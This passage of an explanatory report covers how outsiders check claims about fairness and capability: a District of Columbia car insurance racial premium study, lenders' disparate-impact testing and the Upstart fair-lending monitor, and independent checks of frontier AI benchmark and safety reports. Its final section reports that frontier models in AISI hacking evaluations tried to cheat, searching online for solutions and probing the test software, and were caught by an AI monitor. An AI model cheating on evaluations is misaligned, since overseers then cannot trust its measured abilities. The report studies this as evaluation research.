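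DISB's *Report on Market Conduct Examination* defines prices as racially equitable if the difference in average premium between groups is small enough after accounting for allowed factors. It sets no threshold for "small enough" because the aim was only to measure the gap. A factor was allowed if, like driving record, it had a plausible link to losses that an ordinary customer could understand, or if nobody expected it to correlate strongly with race.

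White drivers paid $705 a year on average, Asian and Pacific Islander drivers $722, Hispanic drivers $849 and Black drivers $1,031. Black drivers paid $326, or 46%, more than white drivers. ORCAA added factors to a linear regression to see how much of this gap they could explain. Accounting for the driver's age, driving record and a few other characteristics reduced the gap to $295. Adding marital status, coverage limits, lapses in past coverage and other factors reduced it to $271, so all these factors together explained only about a sixth of the gap.

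Insurers in the study were also asked what they had done about bias. None indicated that they had tried to minimise potential bias before using a rating factor, or even checked whether the factor correlated with race. Some may have done so without mentioning it, but if none did, insurers had no existing tests from which the regulator could have learned about the gap.

Reviewing the models had not revealed the gap either; it became visible only when someone compared what people paid. DISB's actuaries approve all car insurance rates in the District, including those in the study. An earlier examination of specific insurers' models had found that they worked as intended and contained no factor that would directly introduce bias, but it could not determine whether unintentional bias was present.

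### What the gap in car insurance prices means

Black drivers also cost insurers more. The premiums here differ slightly from those above because they cover the 237,595 policies from 2019 and 2020 for which ORCAA could link premiums to claims.

| Estimated race | Average premium | Average losses | Losses per dollar of premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | $710 | $256 | $0.36 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | $735 | $280 | $0.38 |
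| Hispanic | $859 | $370 | $0.43 |
| Black | $1,024 | $612 | $0.60 |

Losses for Black drivers were 2.38 times those for white drivers, but their premiums were only 1.44 times as high. If insurers had charged each group in proportion to its losses, the racial gap in prices would have been wider. NAMIC, a trade group for mutual insurers, called the method flawed and argued that the results did not support a finding of unfair discrimination anyway. The Consumer Federation of America's *Landmark Washington Report on Unintentional Bias Finds Racial Premium Gap* emphasised the $326 difference and called for changes to prevent such unfairness.

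Colorado's statutory definition and its draft test would treat the District's premium gap differently. Under the statutory definition, a negative outcome must exceed what losses reasonably explain, and the District's overall gap probably would not qualify. Under the draft test, which was written for life insurance, the gap would easily exceed the 5% threshold that triggers a search for the cause. Black drivers paid about 17% more than the study's average premium of $884.

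Group averages also do not show whether individual drivers pay a fair price. In every group, more than 80% of drivers had no claims during the period. A careful driver with a low credit score may pay more because other people with low scores make more claims. Actuaries would generally accept this if the score predicts losses. DISB wants such factors to pass a "balancing test", but it has not designed one. To pass, a factor's value for predicting losses would have to outweigh its role as a stand-in for race.

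The reasons for the higher losses are unclear. DISB suggests that wealthier drivers may have better roads and off-street parking, and may pay for some damage themselves instead of making a claim. It found no evidence that Black drivers drive less safely, but it had no data on driving skill, so this finding is weak reassurance. Black drivers did have more at-fault accidents or minor violations on record, and the department could not tell how much differences in enforcement contributed.

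The study also cannot show which pricing factors produced the gap. It did not collect credit-based insurance scores or home-ownership discounts, which are two of the most likely explanations and were part of the reason for the project. The published results also combine all the insurers, so a gap could arise even if no insurer treated its own customers differently. Suppose one company charges everyone $600 and another charges everyone $1,000. If 80% of Black drivers and 30% of white drivers buy from the expensive one, they pay $920 and $720 on average. This is plausible because quotes through insurance agents were lower than quotes through other channels, and Black customers were less likely to use agents.

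Errors in the race labels could have made the measured gap too small or too large. The District bans insurers from setting prices by area, which removes one way for an address to affect both the label and the price. But wealth and credit can vary by neighbourhood, so the label and the price may still be connected.

The regulator controlled the method, which was an advantage over a self-test because no insurer could pick its own labels, adjustments or threshold. But the insurers still supplied the data, and neither DISB nor ORCAA audited it for accuracy or completeness. A company could have made its customers' prices look more equal by leaving out unfavorable records. It had little to gain from doing so, since the study named no offenders and set no penalty, but a test with consequences would need a data audit.

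### What insurance regulators are able to check

The District's study shows that a small regulator can measure discrimination with outside help, though slowly. The Consumer Federation of America's *Letter Calling for Swift Release of Report on Unfair Bias* (2024) pressed the department for results more than a year after it ordered the data. When the draft came out in May 2024, the newest policies in the main period were over two years old. Much of the difficulty came from the insurers' records. Insurers coded driving histories in so many ways that ORCAA reduced them to three categories, and some supplied data that made it impossible to match claims to premiums.

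Most state regulators are starting with the simpler task of finding out what AI insurers use. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, has written a questionnaire called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, formerly the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. Twelve states, including Colorado, began a trial of it in March 2026. *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, a guide from the law firm Foley, describes the questionnaire's four parts, which cover how much AI the insurer uses, how it governs that use, the details of high-risk systems, and the data that go into its models.

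Some states used the questionnaire in examinations they had already planned, while others sent it separately. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* reported that industry groups had complained before the trial that it was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies, which could face penalties for what they disclosed. Scott Kosnoff, a lawyer quoted in Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot*, thought regulators mostly wanted "to get smart about how insurers are using AI".

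The published lessons from the trial are mostly about how to ask better questions. NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a staff summary of the revisions, lists several:

- Regulators now ask outright for an inventory of models, which the earlier version only implied.
- Insurers that answer the governance checklist must give the document and page that support each answer.
- New questions cover how insurers explain their models and how they oversee models from other companies.
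- The regulator can set the threshold below which a model is too minor to report, or let the insurer set it and disclose what it chose.

Page references should make false or empty answers easier to catch. But if an insurer sets the threshold, it also decides which of its models the regulator hears about. None of the listed changes adds a comparison of outcomes by race. The questionnaire asks whether a model uses race or ethnicity as an input, but the gap in the District appeared even though insurers' pricing plans did not use race.

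At the association's August 2026 meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, gave regulators another reason for caution about written answers. According to the minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), Imsirovic said that two companies can have the same policy but very different governance in practice, and that a monitoring dashboard that never leads to change is weak evidence. Better evidence would be a case where an employee challenged a model's result or stopped the process. When a commissioner asked whether insurers were putting their procedures in writing, Imsirovic replied that most of what AM Best hears comes through conversation and that it had not seen much documentation.

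The association planned to revise the questionnaire further and consider the final version at its autumn meeting, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. Individual states may go beyond the questionnaire. Rodriguez's *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (4 December 2026) reported that Connecticut, one of the twelve trial states, had proposed requiring insurers to keep testing AI after deployment and to have a way to halt its unauthorised actions.

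## Lenders' fairness tests and the outside monitor at Upstart

Unlike Colorado's insurers, American lenders have worked for decades under laws that regulators read as banning disparate impact. The main one is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which covers all kinds of credit. Home loans also fall under the Fair Housing Act. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (April 2021) reports that many lenders routinely test their credit models for disparate impact, although regulators have never prescribed a method. It was the first of four reports on Upstart, an online lender, by the law firm Relman Colfax.

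A disparate-impact case has three steps. First, the plaintiff shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The lender can then show that the practice serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, which *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) describes as a process that would serve the lender's goals equally well with less disparate impact.

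Rejected applicants rarely have the data to build an alternative model, but a lender that tests for discrimination may build one. Suppose a bank's analysts find a racial gap in approvals and design a model that narrows it, but managers reject that model because it is slightly less accurate. If an applicant sues, the bank's files could supply the evidence of both the gap and a less discriminatory alternative. A bank that never tested has no such files, even if its model discriminates more.

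### The legal privilege for self-tests

Congress tried to reduce this risk in 1996 by creating privileges for lenders' self-tests under ECOA and the Fair Housing Act (Federal Reserve Board 1997). These privileges let lenders keep their findings private if they fix the problems they find, whereas the EPA's Audit Policy rewards disclosure.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers the rule, section 1002.15 of Regulation B. The text and official comments in the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* define a self-test narrowly. The lender must run it voluntarily and design it specifically to check compliance with ECOA. The test must also produce information that the lender could not get from its loan and application files. The standard example is a lender that sends fictitious applicants to its own branches, often in pairs with similar finances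 but different races. A statistical analysis of existing loan files does not qualify.

This definition suits a bank whose loan officers make the decisions, but it is of little use to a bank that uses a model. A model that does not use race will give the same score to two fictitious applicants who differ only in race. Disparate impact appears only across many real applicants, and measuring it requires the files that the definition excludes. Using past loans to search for a better model would apparently fall outside the privilege too. A lender can still claim other protections for this work, such as attorney-client privilege.

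If a test qualifies, the privilege covers its results, the data it created, the analysis and the drafts. Government agencies cannot obtain or use this material in an ECOA investigation, and neither agencies nor applicants can use it to prove a violation in an ECOA lawsuit. The privilege does not cover the fact that the lender ran a test, or the test's method, scope or dates. It also does not apply in a case brought only under a state's fair-lending law.

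To qualify for this protection, a lender whose test shows that a violation more likely than not occurred must identify the policy that probably caused it, determine the extent of the violation and take steps reasonably likely to remedy it. The lender must compensate any applicant whom the test identifies as a likely victim, but need not search old files for others. A judge can inspect the results in private and reject the lender's view that nothing needs fixing.

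A lender loses the privilege if it

- voluntarily discloses any part of the results to an applicant, a government agency or the public;
- uses the results to defend itself against a charge of discrimination;
- cannot produce the records needed to decide whether the privilege applies.

A lender may show the results to an outside auditor who works for it. The first condition stops a lender from publishing only the favorable results of a test, but it does not appear to stop the lender from publishing one favorable test and keeping a different, worse one secret.

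These conditions also make it hard for outsiders to learn how often lenders use the privilege, since a lender that publishes its results loses the privilege. The routine model testing that Relman Colfax describes suggests that many lenders test their models without this protection, because such testing mostly consists of the statistical analysis that the privilege excludes.

### Disparate impact after the 2026 rule

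The legal risk from a bad test result has changed. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule, effective 21 July, stating that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments, mostly opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account by a consumer law group, says the rule removed an "effects test" that had been in Regulation B since 1977. The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

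Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) says that mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and that the rule does not alter state laws, such as New Jersey's, that allow them. The rule is likely to have its largest effects on credit cards, personal loans, car loans and some small-business credit. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA.

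A personal lender now risks less if a test finds a racial gap, because the CFPB will not act on it. But the lender also has less reason to test, since the threat of enforcement was a large part of what made testing worthwhile. The remaining risk comes partly from state law, where the federal privilege gives no protection. A cautious lender might therefore keep testing in case the courts or a later administration restore the old reading of the law, while a less cautious one could stop to save money.

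### Searching for a less discriminatory model

To look for a less discriminatory alternative, a lender trains many versions of its model, dropping or swapping variables and changing training settings. It then measures each version's accuracy and the gap between groups. Suppose a model uses both an applicant's income and the average test score at the applicant's college. If income already provides most of the information about repayment that the test score does, dropping the score reduces accuracy only slightly. If the scores also differ by race, dropping them narrows the gap.

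Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that a less discriminatory alternative almost always exists, because many different models can predict the same outcome equally well. Relman Colfax is less optimistic. In its experience, the alternatives that lenders find often score somewhat worse on accuracy, because the lender built the original model to maximize that score. These views are compatible if the search misses the best alternatives, or if the differences in score are too small to matter in practice. A lender therefore has to decide how much measured accuracy to give up, which was the subject of the dispute at Upstart.

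### How choosing among many models can mislead

A lender that searches through many models for the fairest one also tends to overestimate how fair its choice is. Suppose every model it tries would approve 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants in the long run, for a true impact ratio of 0.8. The lender tests each model on 400 Black applicants and knows the white approval rate precisely. Any one model has only about a 2.4% chance of reaching a ratio of 0.9 by luck. If the lender tries 20 models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 0.9 is about 38%, and with 100 models it is about 91%. Models tested on the same applicants make similar errors, so the real chances would be lower, but the chosen model's ratio would still tend to fall back towards 0.8 on new applicants.

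Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, named this problem after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses until one looks statistically significant. A lender can d-hack without meaning to, because searching for a less discriminatory alternative involves choosing the model with the smallest gap. The paper demonstrates the effect in experiments. The Data Science Institute's *D-Hacking* (2022), an early plan for the project, describes the basic design. The researchers would search a large family of accurate models, pick the one that looked fairest in the search data, and measure it again on data held back. They expected that model to do worse the second time.

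Black, Gillis and Hall also examine how discrimination law and recent proposals for AI rules treat robustness, meaning whether a model stays fair on new data, and recommend policies to prevent d-hacking in high-stakes uses. The simplest safeguard is a held-back sample, but it works only if the lender uses it once. If the lender resumes its search whenever the held-back result is poor, that sample becomes part of the search. An auditor would need to know how many models the lender tried and how often it looked at the held-back data.

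The choice of sample can also make a fairness test misleading. Relman Colfax warns that equal approval rates among a lender's applicants should not reassure anyone if the lender's marketing has already screened out disadvantaged people.

The choice of metric can also hide a disparity, even when nobody is cheating. *Fairness Hacking* gives the example of COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at roughly equal rates, which looks fair. But Black defendants had a higher overall rate of reoffending, so those who did not reoffend inevitably received higher risk scores, on average, than white defendants who did not. A lender could similarly report that its scores predict default equally well for every group while approving far fewer Black applicants.

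*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) proposes multiverse analysis as a defence. The tester computes the fairness score under every reasonable combination of choices and examines all the results, so that one favourable score cannot be treated as representative.

### How Upstart came to have an outside monitor

Upstart arranges loans funded by banks and investors, using a machine-learning model that predicts whether an applicant will default or repay early. These predictions determine the interest rate and whether the applicant gets an offer. The model uses applicants' education as an input. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, published quotes it had requested for a hypothetical 24-year-old, changing only the college. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of a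 $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart replied that about half of the price differences came from changes to its model and to the credit report used for the quotes. The group disputed this.

Upstart had been testing itself since at least 2017, when the CFPB gave it a letter saying the agency did not currently intend to take action over its model. In return, Upstart agreed to report its fair-lending tests. In 2019 the CFPB announced that the tests showed no disparities requiring further analysis under the agreed plan. It also reported Upstart's finding, which it had not replicated, that the model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, with increases of 23% to 29% for the groups tested.

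Even if the figures were right, they would not show that the gap between groups had narrowed. If the traditional model had an impact ratio of 0.80, and approvals rose by 29% for white applicants and 23% for Black applicants, the ratio would fall to 0.76. If approvals instead rose by 23% for white applicants and 29% for Black applicants, it would rise to 0.84. A CFPB letter of November 2020 renewed the arrangement and required Upstart to research less discriminatory models, but Upstart still ran the tests itself.

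Under pressure from several senators, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, Upstart began grouping colleges by their graduates' income instead of their students' admission-test scores. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges with mostly minority students were on average equal to the rest. On 1 December 2020 it agreed with the two organisations to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

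The contract, published as the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), gave the monitor more independence than most company-paid auditors have. Upstart paid up to $1.75 million, but the fee could not depend on the findings. Upstart could not dismiss the monitor without good cause, and its critics had to agree to any replacement. The monitor chose the tests after consulting everyone involved, had the final say over its reports, and could demand whatever data it reasonably needed. The contract also ruled out attorney-client privilege between Upstart and the monitor.

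In return, the two organisations promised not to sue Upstart over its lending platform under ECOA or the Fair Housing Act while the agreement lasted. The monitor could not publish Upstart's specific test results. Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations, but the organisations could not ask a court to enforce that promise. If Upstart refused, they could only end the agreement, which would free them to sue over discrimination.

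### What the monitor found

The monitor's second report, published in November 2021, examined applications from the first quarter of that year. The monitor considered a search for alternatives necessary when a group's impact ratio fell below 0.9, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule's 0.8. The approval ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.9, but the ratios for women and the other groups tested did not. Some groups paid higher interest rates on average, but the differences were below the monitor's threshold. No single variable in the model appeared to be a close stand-in for race, but the monitor could not rule out that the model combined several harmless-looking variables into one.

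The monitor used the same race estimates that Upstart used in its own tests. These were based on surnames and addresses, and any errors in them would have affected both sets of tests. The monitor searched for alternatives in a replica of Upstart's model, then checked promising ones in the company's own system.

The third report (September 2022) presented two alternative models. The monitor judged accuracy by Upstart's main error score, where lower is better. The current model's average score had a standard error of 10 points (its typical variation by chance), so the monitor would accept an alternative that scored up to 10 points worse.

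| Compared with Upstart's current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Within the monitor's 10-point limit | Yes | No |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, and at least 0.9 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart would have earned more in fees from either alternative model, while its partners would have expected to earn less. But the profit estimates assume that the current model's predictions are exactly right, so they treat any extra borrower an alternative approves as being as risky as the current model predicted. The monitor's analysis suggested that the current model overestimated defaults. Model 2 was also essentially as good as the current model at identifying who would default.

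The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had replaced its model before the analysis was finished. The monitor instead recommended that Upstart apply the same method to future versions.

### The dispute over accuracy

Upstart rejected the monitor's limit on how much accuracy an alternative model could lose. Both sides tested models on several sets of past loans not used to train them. Upstart compared the current and alternative models on each set and tested whether the difference was statistically significant. The monitor checked whether the alternative's average accuracy fell within the range of chance variation around the current model's average. The two methods could lead to opposite conclusions from the same numbers.

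| Test set | Current model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 484 | 4 |
| 2 | 500 | 506 | 6 |
| 3 | 520 | 525 | 5 |
| 4 | 490 | 494 | 4 |
| 5 | 510 | 516 | 6 |
| Average | 500 | 505 | 5 |
| Standard error of the average | 7.1 | 7.4 | 0.4 |

The alternative is clearly worse under Upstart's method because it performs worse on every set and the average difference is more than ten times its standard error. It is still acceptable under the monitor's method, since 505 is within 7.1 points of 500.

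Upstart's method is better for finding out which model is more accurate. Some sets of loans are harder for both models to predict, and comparing the models set by set removes that variation. But a difference in accuracy can be real and still too small to matter. The monitor argued that Upstart already accepted this much uncertainty whenever it released a model. The monitor also tested a baseline and an alternative on loans from a later period. The alternative had been 8.9 points worse on loans from the original period, but was only 0.4 points worse on the later ones. The monitor urged caution about this result, partly because some information from the later loans had been used to design the alternative.

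One weakness of the monitor's limit is that it depends on how many tests the company runs. With the 15 or more test sets that Upstart used, the limit would have been about 5 points instead of 10, and Model 2 would barely have passed, even though its 4.8-point loss would have harmed investors equally in either case. Some lenders avoid this problem by fixing the acceptable loss in advance, for instance at 5% of an accuracy measure. If they do this before searching for alternatives, they also cannot choose a limit that rules out an inconvenient one.

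Upstart argued that it could sacrifice less accuracy than a bank could, because it relied on outside lenders and investors who were highly sensitive to accuracy. That may be true, but the monitor's final report (March 2024) warned that a company that insists on a new model matching the measured accuracy of its current one will rarely, if ever, adopt a less discriminatory model. Even an elaborate testing programme could then become "window-dressing". The monitor acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart.

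### What the monitor added to Upstart's own tests

Upstart's internal analyses for the same quarter also showed a gap for Black applicants that was large by the monitor's standard. With the monitor in place, the public learned of the gap, and it triggered a search for alternatives. When the finding came out, Upstart called approval disparities "an industry-wide challenge", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. In terms of the miss rate, the monitor probably improved the reporting of faults more than their detection.

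Upstart also changed how it tests, adopting nearly all the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.9 threshold, better searches for alternatives and tighter limits on variables that could stand in for age. But it planned to use its newest technique for reducing gaps mainly when the ratio fell below 0.8, citing cost. Upstart's joint statement with the two organisations at the end of the monitorship says that the company believed its own approach could substantially reduce approval disparities, but that the monitor did not validate this.

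The public reports do not give the size of the gap, so readers cannot tell whether Black applicants' impact ratio was 0.89 or 0.6. The final report also does not show whether the gap shrank during the three years. Outsiders can therefore conclude that Upstart's testing procedures improved, but they cannot tell whether its lending became fairer.

Upstart may also be unrepresentative of other lenders. It agreed to outside testing after public criticism, and the monitor suspected that many companies would have refused to share similar data. The monitor and the parties asked regulators to review lenders' tests routinely and to explain when a lender should adopt a less discriminatory model. Under the CFPB's 2026 rule, ECOA in effect never requires a lender to adopt one for loans that the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover.

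## Frontier AI companies' test scores against outside checks

Anyone who can use a frontier AI model can check some of the scores its developer publishes by giving it the same questions. This doesn't require a contract, whereas Upstart's monitor needed one to see how the company tested its model for discrimination. Outsiders who have run these checks have mostly got similar results. Developers' safety claims are much harder to check, because their published reports leave out details that a second tester would need, and AI models may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

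### Scores on a shared science test

Developers usually announce a new model with its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that many companies use. A common one is GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts can answer and most other people cannot.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared developers' GPQA Diamond scores with scores from its own runs. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. The models came out between 2023 and 2025.

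| Model | Developer | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
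| Mistral Large | Mistral | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. Of the seven scores developers reported themselves, six were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference was 1.1 points. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch's, at least six of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time. The table is therefore compatible with either honest reporting or a slight tendency to overstate.

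Epoch's method could only have detected large overstatements, because a developer's score had to differ from Epoch's by about 4 to 6 points, depending on the model, to count as significant. Epoch runs most models 16 times on this test, which averages out most of the randomness in their answers, so the remaining uncertainty probably comes mainly from which questions are on the test. The developers used the same questions, so comparing the answers to each question, much as Upstart compared two models on each set of loans, would remove that uncertainty. Epoch would need the developers' answers to do this, not just their scores.

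One clear exception, not shown in the table, is the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. Anthropic reported a score of 65%, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch believes different test settings caused the gap. It could not identify which ones, because those who run benchmarks often do not publish their prompt or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

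Such settings vary even between standard tools. Epoch found that one popular program for running GPQA Diamond sets the temperature to 0 and another to 0.5, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Prompts can matter more. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a Chinese model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it used the developer's prompt for the mathematics questions. The prompt contained only instructions for laying out the answer, but scores were 5–10% lower without it.

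### Comparisons from 2026

A larger comparison found a bigger gap. In SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), Sam Donahue collected 194 pairs of scores, each with a developer's result and an independent evaluator's result for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval: 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

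Some of those 5 points may come from differences in how the two sides ran the tests. Donahue used an AI model to match the names of models and benchmarks across databases and, where records were incomplete, to judge whether the test conditions were comparable. The project's audit of its own methods listed 27 problems. SPAR's *How We Built This* describes a 0.2-point gap as typical of the average, which contradicts the 5-point figure unless most gaps are small and a minority of large ones pull up the average.

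Developers also choose which test results to publish. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected for its report, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. When CAISI evaluated it on nine benchmarks in April 2026, the model was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On GPQA Diamond, where CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result, V4 Pro nearly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (90% against 91%), but it fell well behind on PortBench, a non-public programming test that CAISI built (44% against 60%).

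CAISI may not have been neutral, since it is an American agency and was assessing DeepSeek, a competitor to American companies. But it had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

The assessment of GLM-5.2 in July followed the same pattern. CAISI reproduced the scores that the developer, Z.ai, had reported on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's own programming test the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai had published no benchmark results on the model's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards against misuse. When CAISI tested the safeguards, the model refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing software exploits.

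### Why these scores are easy to check

Benchmark scores, much like chimney gas in Gujarat, are easy to check because a second tester can measure the same thing in the same way. On a test like GPQA Diamond, outsiders can get the questions, each question has one correct answer, and a computer can mark the responses. If the developer lets people download the model, as DeepSeek and Z.ai do, evaluators can run it on their own machines. Epoch also publishes its test code and, for GPQA Diamond, the models' answers, so others can check its work. A developer that invented a score would run a high risk of being caught.

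*The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on downloadable language models and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. In 22 of the 40, the developer had copied some or all of its competitors' scores from other reports. Readers of those comparisons cannot tell how much of a difference in scores comes from the models and how much from the test settings.

A score can also be repeatable and still misleading. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix software bugs, after it found evidence that models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training. Anyone who reran the test would get the same inflated score. A non-public test such as PortBench reduces this problem but makes the tester's work harder for others to check.

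### How much of what developers claim can be verified

*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) examined 61 claims about the performance, safety and reliability of AI models, taken from 16 public documents by 12 developers. It found that a reader could verify 21% of the claims, or about 13, using only the information released with them. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the tests and a lack of access to what a second tester would need.

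The other 79% of claims may still be true. Chaudhury's overall figure also does not separate safety claims from the rest, but Mahule compares the two in *From Claims to Compliance*. Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards (descriptions that developers post alongside their models) and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford University.

| | All claims | Safety claims |
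|---|---|---|
| Well supported | 38.1% | 26.3% |
| Unsubstantiated | 20.1% | 28.1% |

Both studies depend on the researcher's own scale for judging claims. The model cards Mahule studied came from Hugging Face, a site where developers of all sizes post models, so the percentages may not apply to the largest companies.

### What was missing from chemical and biological test reports

When the largest companies release a model, they describe their safety tests of it in a document called a system card. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti compared three of the most detailed system cards, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a reporting standard called STREAM. The standard lists what outsiders need to know to judge a test of whether a model could help someone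 make a chemical or biological weapon.

OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. No company met seven of the criteria for any test. Among other things, none of them gave

- an example question from the test;
- a full account of elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing time that testers used to get the best performance out of the model;
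- the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion about the danger.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons. Without an example question, a reader cannot tell whether the questions asked for facts or required the model to plan and reason, which would reveal much more about how useful the model could be to an attacker. Companies have good reasons to keep most such questions private, but they could publish one with the sensitive parts removed, as OpenAI did in earlier research.

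A model can look less capable than it is if the tester makes little effort to elicit its abilities. On GPQA Diamond, a developer wants a high score and has every reason to find the best prompt. On a test for dangerous abilities, a low score can let the company release the model with fewer safeguards, so a half-hearted test works in its favour. If a prompt about the layout of answers can change a mathematics score by 5–10%, a reader who does not know how a weapons test was run cannot rule out a similar effect there.

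Wording also strongly affects tests of how models tend to behave. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether 17 text models and 6 speech models disclose that they are AI when asked. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in responses, while the choice of model explained 10–18%.

The third missing item is a statement, made before testing, of which results would worry the company. Without one, the company can find reasons to treat almost any score as acceptable. Anthropic had published a threshold for each test, but not how it would combine the results into a conclusion.

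Other omissions made particular results hard to interpret. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed, McCaslin and Righetti added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison is biased in the model's favor.

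A test's format can also hide progress. OpenAI's system card reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and the older o1 on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation that created the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must pick every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so OpenAI was not concealing the difference. But a reader of the system card would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology than the old one.

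The comparison covers three system cards from the spring of 2025 and leaves out red-teaming and experiments with human volunteers. It says that reporting seemed to be becoming more detailed. If details are too sensitive to publish, it suggests that the company show them to an independent party, which would then state publicly whether the testing followed good practice.

### Models that cheat on tests

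Even a tester who wants an accurate answer and has full access may not get one. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five models it examined, from OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes tried to cheat.

The tests measured hacking ability. Each model had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system, under rules about what it could do. AISI counted any action that broke the rules or went outside the task as cheating, whether or not the model seemed to be trying to deceive. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. Their ways of cheating included looking for solutions online and probing the software that ran the test.

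To find these attempts, AISI used another AI model to read the full record of each run. It refined this monitor to reduce false alarms, then used cases of cheating that staff had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts:

| Model | Developer | Test runs with an attempt to cheat |
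|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

AISI treats these rates as minimums because the monitor may have missed some attempts. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with model capability, which suggests to AISI that the details of a model's training matter more.

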